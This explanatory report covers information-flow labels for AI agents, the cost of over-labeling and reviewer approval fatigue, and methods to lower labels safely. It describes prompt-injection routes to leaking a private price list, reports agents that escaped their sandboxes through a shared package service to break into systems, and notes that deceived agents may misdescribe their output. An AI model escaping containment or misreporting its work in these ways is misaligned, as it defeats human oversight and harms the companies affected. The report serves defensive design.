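Kolluri and colleagues object to counting every refused action as a failed task, since in practice the software would usually ask the user for approval. Their February 2026 study measures how much an agent relies on these approvals. "Human-in-the-loop load" is the total number of approvals the agent needs across the tasks it completes. TCR@*k* is the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes without any.

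They compared four agents on AgentDojo. The first had no labels and asked before every consequential action, as many coding agents do. The second used labels and asked only when an action broke a policy. The third was FIDES. The fourth, Prudentia, was a version of FIDES that also tells the model what the labels and policies are, so that it can plan around them. With GPT-5, the results were:

| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with none | Total approvals |
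|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic planner with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Whether labels add or save work depends on what a company does now. An agent that uses labels is slower than one that never asks anyone, but it interrupts people less than one that asks about everything.

The approval totals cover only completed tasks, so an agent that fails more often can have a lower total. With GPT-4o, FIDES needed 7.8 approvals and Prudentia 23.8, but FIDES completed fewer tasks. Prudentia's planning also cost about 4 to 6 cents per task with that model, compared with 1 cent or less for the basic planner with labels, though a few cents is little compared with the cost of an employee's time.

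Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it asks the user about data instead of actions. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the agent can ask the user once to confirm that the email is trustworthy, then carry out all ten, instead of asking for ten approvals. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately offered no such shortcut for confidentiality, because whether private information may be sent out depends on the situation. This seldom mattered under their policy for outgoing messages, which allowed sending whenever the context was trusted. But if a company always checks the recipients against the label, ten harmless files labeled private would need ten approvals.

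### Over-classification in government

Governments were marking harmless documents as classified long before companies used agents. Goitein (2023) told a Senate committee that every government study of the problem since President Roosevelt's 1940 order on classification had reported widespread over-classification.

At a hearing reported by ExecutiveGov, Senator Peters said that, according to experts, between 50 and 90 percent of classified material could be public without harming national security. This wide range is a matter of opinion, since nobody has read all the material. Peters also put the cost of maintaining the classification system at $18 billion a year.

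Audits of actual documents found lower rates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) describes an official review of records that agencies had withdrawn from public access at the National Archives. In the sample, 24 percent of the withdrawals were clearly inappropriate and another 12 percent were questionable. The Federation also reported that the Government Accountability Office reviewed 111 classified Defense Department documents and questioned the classification of 29, or 26 percent. A questioned decision isn't necessarily wrong, and officials dispute such findings. When the department's inspector general published a report on over-classification, the Federation's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* called it a "defective product" and asked for a new one.

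The archives audit is the closest of these to the memo in Case A, because the public had been able to read the records before someone restricted them. But trained people made those decisions one record at a time, and about a quarter were clearly wrong. A folder's default label is applied without considering each file, so its error rate depends entirely on what people and agents save there. In a folder used mainly for public research, the error rate could be far above 25 percent.

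None of these figures measures the harm done by a wrong label, which is hard to estimate because it consists largely of things that didn't happen. Unredacted (2024) quotes the best-known attempt to weigh that harm, from the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. The commission rejected, as a leftover from the Cold War, the assumption that the risk of accidental disclosure outweighs the benefits of sharing information more widely. An office has less at stake, but it suffers a similar loss when a colleague in another department never sees research the company has already paid for.

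### How readily people approve

Labeling a file private when it doesn't need to be does little harm if somebody checks the file and releases it, but the evidence on repeated approvals suggests that people often don't check.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test how users respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

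Fatigue explains some of this. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. But even 17 percent is poor, so prompting people less often wouldn't be enough to make this kind of review reliable.

Anthropic published the study to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than employees would. Many people find a shell command harder to judge than a one-page memo, so the exact rate may not apply to files. Still, a reviewer who has released forty harmless memos seems unlikely to read the next one closely.

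People also turn off permission checks. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had either skipped them entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks disabled. An office employee might similarly mark every file Public before saving it, or paste the memo into a personal email account. Over-labeling can therefore cause leaks, which a count of blocked files would not include.

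By contrast, users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed. They may have disliked the plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. Users seem to pay more attention when asked about what the agent intends to do than when asked for permission.

### The cost of marking public material private

No published study appears to isolate the effect of labeling artifacts private when they were made only from public sources. AgentDojo mixes that effect with the much larger effect of untrusted text, the simulation has no real tasks, and the government audits count wrong labels without tracking their consequences. A direct test would give agents tasks with only public inputs and run each task twice, once with the saved files labeled public and once with them labeled private, keeping the trust labels unchanged. It would compare completed tasks, approvals and time.

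This hasn't been tested directly, but existing results suggest that a private label on a memo does almost no harm if the memo stays in the company and no agent opens it again. The employee who requested the memo can still read it, and so can any colleague the label allows.

Labeling too much as private may stop an agent from completing tasks that require it to send information out. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, the checks did not reduce the basic planner's completion rate. Costa and colleagues explain that many of the tools could run in an untrusted context as long as the recipients were allowed to read the data, and they always were. If a blanket rule had marked the same data private, the checks would have blocked those calls. The experiment doesn't show how many tasks would have failed, but the tasks evidently depended on accurate confidentiality labels.

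Reuse can make the cost grow quickly. Suppose a share *q* of the harmless files in a workspace have private labels by mistake, and an agent opens *m* of them for a new task. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one makes the agent's context private is

1 − (1 − q)^m

If one public file in 20 is mislabeled as private, an agent that opens 20 public files has a 64 percent chance of opening at least one labeled private. Under a rule that marks the whole workspace private, the chance is 100 percent from the first file. An agent that opens last month's summary of public prices to update it would then need approval for each new web search, even though anyone can look up both the old and new prices.

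Careless approval also reduces what the company gets in return. Suppose that reviewing a blocked file takes $5 worth of an employee's time and that a leak would cost $50,000. If reviewers caught every sensitive file, the block would pay for itself as long as more than one blocked file in 10,000 was sensitive:

5 ÷ 50,000 = 1/10,000

If they caught only 13.6 percent, as in Anthropic's experiment, the threshold would be

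5 ÷ (0.136 × 50,000) = 1/1,360

and at the 5 percent rate seen after 50 prompts, it would be one in 500. The dollar amounts are invented, but the direction doesn't depend on them. Each harmless file that a company adds to the queue lowers the share of sensitive ones in it, and also makes the reviewer less likely to catch them.

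## Ways to lower a label safely

A company can keep strict labels by default and lower them only when it has a good reason. In Case B, where the agent also opened the internal price list, the company might be able to show that nothing from the list went into the memo's text, or that the memo would have been much the same without it. If it can't show either, someone with authority over the price list can still decide to release the memo.

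### Separate sessions

The safest approach is to keep the label from rising at all. A company can do its public research in a session that has no access to private files, and do the private work in another:

1. The public session receives only the request to "summarize the prices on these twelve pages." It can browse the web but can't open company files. Its memo gets the label (untrusted, everyone).
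2. The private session opens the memo and the price list and writes a comparison, which gets the label (untrusted, sales team).
3. The employee sends the memo to the partner and keeps the comparison inside the company.

Nobody has to judge what influenced the memo, because the price list was never in the context that produced it. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* that whenever the company knows in advance which label the output needs, software can avoid retrieving any document with a stricter label.

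Information can pass from the public session to the private one but not back. Suppose the private session finds that only three of the competitor's products threaten the company's sales. If it asks the public session to research those three, the request reveals which products the company sees as threats, so somebody has to approve it as a release.

The sessions also can't share anything that both can write to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI ran agents in separate sandboxes that used the same service for downloading software packages. The agents used that service to exchange messages and get around the limits on their network access, then broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an office, an agent's long-term memory could also connect two sessions. If the public session retrieves an unlabeled note from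 yesterday's private session, the price list is back in the context even though nobody opened it.

### Variables the planner never reads

FIDES can separate material within a single session. Before adding a tool result to the context, it checks whether the result's label is stricter than the context's. If so, FIDES stores the result in a variable, and the planning model receives only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the contents when the tool runs. A second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, can read variables and write its answer into a new one. The answer's label is the join of the context's label and the labels of everything the quarantined model read.

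In Case B, the task could run like this:

| Step | Label of the stored result |
|---|---|
| Fetch the twelve pages | untrusted, everyone |
| Open the price list | trusted, sales team |
| Quarantined model summarizes the pages | untrusted, everyone |
| Quarantined model compares the pages with the price list | untrusted, sales team |

The planning model's context stays trusted and public. The model can email the partner the summary but not the comparison. If it mistakenly gives the quarantined model both sources for the summary, the summary gets the stricter label, which blocks the email.

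This also helps in Case C. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient come from a trusted context, but letting the message's content draw on the web. Hidden instructions on one of the pages could then make the summary false or empty, but they couldn't open the price list or redirect the email.

The drawback is that the planning model can't act on data hidden from it. Costa and colleagues call a task data dependent if the actions it requires depend on the data, as when an agent has to read a to-do list to find out what to do. Such tasks made up 5 percent of AgentDojo's office work and 10 percent of its travel tasks, but more than 40 percent of its banking and Slack tasks. A planner that could pass variables along but not read their contents resisted every attack even without policy checks, but it completed only about 47 percent of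 the tasks, compared with 84 percent for the basic planner.

These tests don't show how well an agent would work with hidden company files, because FIDES hid only untrusted text. Prudentia, the version built by Kolluri and colleagues, also hides only untrusted text. Before the agent opens a variable, it has to explain why and list the tools it expects to call afterward. But if it opens one without asking the user to vouch for the contents, the software opens all the others too, because the context is already untrusted. A company that also hid private files this way would have to change this behavior, or opening a web page would also bring the price list into the context.

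### How much yes-or-no answers can leak

Sometimes the planning model needs one fact about a hidden file before it can continue. FIDES lets it query the quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no, or to one item from a fixed list. In Costa and colleagues' example, the planning model checks this way whether any of three emails requests a meeting. If one does, it has the quarantined model copy the details into a variable for the calendar tool, without ever reading the emails itself.

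FIDES can record an answer's type in its label. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no answers lowest, then choices from a list, then free text. A policy could therefore accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from a private file but reject a free-text answer from the same file.

An answer with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so *n* answers carry at most

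n × log₂ k

bits. That is one bit for each yes-or-no answer and three for each choice from a list of eight.

Many answers carry less. Suppose the company's price is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000. The answer to "Is it above $500?" carries a full bit, while the answer to "Is it exactly $100?" carries about 0.01 bits on average, because it is nearly always no. But somebody who picks the questions well can get close to the maximum every time:

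| Secret | Yes-or-no answers needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the company plans to enter the market | 1 |
| The month of a launch in the coming year | 4 |
| One price from $1 to $1,000 | 10 |
| A random 16-character password | 105 |
| A list of 500 such prices | About 5,000 |

A one-bit limit therefore protects a password from a single question but doesn't protect the plan. FIDES's type labels also don't record how many answers have been given. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the software would treat the hundredth answer like the first. To enforce a limit over time, the company would need a running total for each private file, including answers from earlier sessions.

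An attacker may also be able to choose what the answer means. If the quarantined model reads the web pages and the price list together, an attacker could hide instructions on a page to answer "yes" whenever the company's price is above $500, whatever the planner asked. *The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a password checker, which has to reveal whether each guess is right. In its design, the answer to a guess from an untrusted source can't affect the rest of the program. The same rule would keep private any answer that depended on both the web pages and the price list, but it wouldn't stop a trusted employee from asking 105 questions.

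Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them. The one-bit limit follows from arithmetic, but nobody has used those tests to measure how much an agent can do within that limit.

### Writing the memo again without the private files

Separation requires planning ahead. Often an agent has already read everything by the time somebody wants to send its work outside the company. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed basing the label on the documents that actually influenced the output, and then writing the output again without the others:

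1. The model writes an answer using all the documents. The software gives any unlabeled document the strictest label.
2. The software removes the private documents and measures how likely the model would be to write the same answer without them.
3. If the answer is still about as likely, the model writes a new one from the remaining documents.
4. The software returns only the new answer, with the lower label.

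The second step uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the *n* tokens of an answer the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

The software can lower the label if removing the private documents raises the perplexity by no more than a chosen tolerance, λ.

The method is safe because the model writes a new answer without access to the price list. The recipient never gets the original answer, which may contain traces of the list. A wrong estimate in the second step can make the new answer worse but can't put the list's contents into it, even if an attacker caused the error. This assumes that the documents were labeled correctly to begin with.

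Suppose the agent in Case B opened the price list but used nothing from it. The new memo should be nearly the same as the old one, and it can go to the partner. If the old memo said "12 percent below ours", the software might be expected to notice that this phrase depends on the list and keep the strict label. For a short memo it probably would. For a long one it might not, because perplexity averages over the whole text. Suppose a 500-token memo has a perplexity of 2, and removing the list cuts the probability of the token "12" from 0.9 to 0.01 without affecting the rest. The perplexity becomes

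2 × 90^(1/500) ≈ 2.02

The researchers used a tolerance of 0.2 in their test with agents, and this increase is well within that limit. The partner would get a memo that omits the comparison and so leaks nothing. But the model might invent a comparison to fill the gap, and the employee would have to catch it.

The software also has to remove anything the agent produced after reading the private file. If the agent chose some of its web searches after seeing the price list, FIDES gives the results the list's label, so the new memo can't use them. The decision to lower the label can also reveal a little, since a partner who receives the memo can infer that the private files made little difference to it.

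Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with two sizes of Llama 2, a model family that is now old:

| Test | Labels that could be lowered | Lowered by the smaller model | Lowered by the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 647 | 57% | 39% |
| Conversations with an agent | 20 | 85% | 95% |

In the news test, 19 to 23 percent of the lowered labels left out an article that the answer needed. Rewriting the answers kept these errors from violating the labels' guarantee, but the new answers could differ from the originals.

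A third test used invented personal records, with 14 documents for each question and about 16,000 possible labels. The method found exactly the right labels for 86 percent of the questions. When the researchers asked the model which documents it had used, the smaller version was right 2 percent of the time and the larger one 13 percent. An agent's account of its sources seems a poor basis for lowering a label, at least with models of that generation.

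The agent test consisted of 40 conversations written by hand, and its labels concerned trust, not confidentiality. It gives some reason to think that many labels are stricter than necessary, but a company can't use it to estimate how many of its private labels could be lowered. The safety argument depends on what the software gives the model to read, not on these figures.

The method needs only one extra check and one rewrite when there are two levels, public and private. With many unranked labels, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker can also block the memo, without leaking anything, by adding distracting material that keeps the label strict.

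### Measuring the flow from each passage

Rewriting discards the original text, including any harmless sentence that depended on a private file. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) try to keep the original with Geometric Information Flow (*GIF*), which estimates how much each passage in the context affected each part of the output. A model represents every token as a list of numbers, and GIF calculates how much the model's next-token prediction would change if the numbers for one passage changed slightly. If the prediction would barely change, little information flowed from that passage.

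The score has the form

GIF = ½ × [log(1 + τλ₁) + log(1 + τλ₂) + …]

where τ sets the size of the change and each λ measures how strongly the prediction responds to a change in one direction. (These λs have nothing to do with the tolerance in the previous method.) A passage that has no effect in any direction scores zero. In one example, an agent turns a user's private notes into a public comment that includes a neighbor's name but not the neighbor's address. GIF gives the address a score of zero, whereas a method based on the model's attention weights still marks it as a source.

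Štorek and colleagues proved, with a computer-checked proof, that the score doesn't underestimate the true flow for very small changes:

true flow ≤ GIF + o(τ)

The last term is an error that shrinks faster than τ as the changes get smaller. The proof assumes that the model's output varies smoothly near the actual text. It doesn't cover large changes, such as replacing a price of $100 with $110 or removing the price list, which are the ones that matter for a secret. The exact score also takes a lot of computation, so the software estimates it from random samples, which adds a further chance of error.

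To test the ranking, the researchers used records of agents built on six open-weight models. For each record, they counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens belonged to a planted instruction or private data. They then calculated AUROC, which measures how often this count was higher for a run that broke the rules than for one that didn't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.

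| Benchmark | What goes wrong in it | GIF | Attention-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Prompt injection | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB | Prompt injection | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | Disclosure of private data | 0.75 | 0.57 |

GIF was clearly worse at finding disclosures of private data than at finding prompt injections. A score of 0.75 means it ranked a leaking run below a safe one about a quarter of the time. Its average precision on AgentDAM was 0.44, so averaged across thresholds, more than half of its alarms would have been false. The test also identified the private tokens for the scoring program, so it measured only how well GIF ranked them.

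In the full system, GIF doesn't lower labels by itself. It selects the one to three passages that most influenced a proposed action and passes them, with the user's task, to a language model that judges whether to allow the action. Judges given these excerpts scored 0.97 to 1.22 times as high as the same models given the whole record. A small judge, Qwen 3 8B, matched GPT-5.5 on the two prompt-injection benchmarks at less than 1/81 of the cost.

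A company that uses a closed model can't inspect the model's internal numbers, but it may be able to calculate the scores with a much smaller open model instead. When the researchers used a model up to 200 times smaller than the one that had produced the record, detection rates changed by less than one percentage point. They tested this only on AgentDojo, so it isn't evidence about private data.

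In Case B, GIF would ideally trace "12 percent" to the competitor's $88 and to one row of the price list, and the judge would block the sentence. Tracing would be harder if the memo said that the company's prices were "on average 12 percent higher", because that figure could depend slightly on every row, and none of those rows might make the top three. The judge could also be given the right row and still wrongly allow the sentence, as a content checker can. The proof covers the scores but not the judge's decision. When GIF's system makes a mistake, the partner may receive text that the model wrote with the price list in its context, whereas a mistake by Siddiqui and colleagues' method only leaves the partner with a worse memo.

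### Graded labels

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for graded labels and suggests producing them either by removing or changing inputs to see how the agent's actions change, or by studying the model's internal workings. The paper proposes this as research and doesn't test such a system.

The memo shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose again that the company's price could be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000, and that the competitor charges $88. If the memo says only that the competitor is cheaper, the partner can rule out 88 of the 1,000 prices:

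log₂(1,000 ÷ 912) ≈ 0.13 bits

If it says "12 percent below ours", rounded to the nearest percent, only $100 fits:

log₂(1,000 ÷ 1) ≈ 10 bits

An ordinary label marks both sentences as private, but a graded label would let the company release the vague sentence and hold back the exact one.

The company would still have to decide how many bits are too many, and the limit depends on the secret. One bit reveals the plan to enter the market, while ten bits from a long technical manual may be worthless. The amounts also add up across documents, so the company would need to keep a running total, as with yes-or-no answers.

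GIF doesn't yet supply these numbers. Its scores are in bits, but they measure the effect of small changes to the model's representation of a passage, not how many prices a reader could rule out. In their tests, Štorek and colleagues ranked passages by score and didn't apply a fixed limit on bits.

### Who may lower a label

When none of these methods justifies a lower label, a person or a rule written in advance can still authorize the release. Authority to release data is separate from permission to read it. For example, an employee on the sales team may be allowed to read the price list but not to give it to a partner.

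In the model used by *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017), only code that an owner trusts can lower the label on that owner's secrets. If two people own a secret, both must agree to its release. A memo that drew on the sales team's prices and the strategy team's plan would therefore need approval from both teams. The software could find the owners by looking up who set the labels on the memo's sources.

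Untrusted sources also must not influence the decision. This is robust declassification, the condition behind the "either" policy in FIDES. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) illustrates it with two tiny programs, in which *s* is secret, *p* is public and an outsider may control *u*:

| Program | Robust? |
|---|---|
| Copy *s* to *p* | Yes |
| If *u* = 1, copy *s* to *p* | No |

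*A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) defines the condition to mean that attackers can influence neither the decision to disclose something nor the choice of what to disclose. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) adds the timing of the release. A release can meet the condition and still be unwise. For example, a program that always publishes the secret meets it, because an outsider can't affect what the program does.

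In Case B, the agent has read twelve pages that anyone could have written. One of them might say that the company's partners are already cleared to see its prices. Even if the agent believes this, its request to lower the label should carry no authority, because it comes from an untrusted context. The same applies to any agent that reads the open web directly, though it can still ask for a release.

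Companies can undermine this protection by marking untrusted material as trusted, which security researchers call endorsement. Under the "either" policy, a trusted context is enough for an email to go out. Suppose an employee endorses a web page so that the agent can follow the steps on it. The context stays trusted, so the policy would allow the agent to email the price list to the partner later. The employee meant to vouch only for the page but also removed the check on every later email. A company that allows endorsement should therefore also require the permitted-flow policy for outgoing messages.

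Endorsement can also go wrong when the endorsed material was based on a secret. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of a sealed-bid auction. The auctioneer accepts Alice's bid and sends it to both bidders under a label that is supposed to keep it secret until both agree to open the bids. Bob can't read it, but his software can add one to it and submit the result as his own bid. The auctioneer endorses that bid as Bob's and opens both, and Bob wins. They propose endorsing only information that its provider could have seen. So before vouching for a figure in a supplier's form, a reviewer should check that the agent didn't fill it in from the company's own files.

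### What the reviewer should see

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats people as a weak link that designers have to plan for, since users may approve prompts they don't understand. A user who sees only a request to change a label from Confidential to Public has almost no information for judging whether the change is safe.

Kolluri and colleagues prefer approving a single action to lowering the label generally, because whether something is appropriate to share depends on the situation. The employee would approve sharing the memo's current text with this partner. The price list and the agent's other drafts would keep their labels, and the approval would lapse if the agent changed the memo afterward.

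The explanation on the reviewer's screen should come from the software's records. A deceived agent might write that the memo "contains only public information", and a reviewer who relied on that sentence would let the attacker influence the release. If the screen also shows the agent's reasons, it should mark them as untrusted.

Two of the methods above could supply better evidence. GIF could highlight the private passages that seem to have influenced the memo most, and Siddiqui and colleagues' method could produce a version written without the private files. The notice might then read:

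> This memo uses the internal price list, which the partner may not read. The version written without that list omits one sentence: "The competitor charges $88, 12 percent below ours."

No published test appears to show whether reviewers decide better with such a notice. Two versions of a memo may differ in wording for reasons unrelated to the price list, so the software would have to pick out the differences that matter. But the reviewer would consider one sentence instead of a whole memo, and would know which file it came from. If they decided against releasing the sentence, the company could send the version written without the price list.
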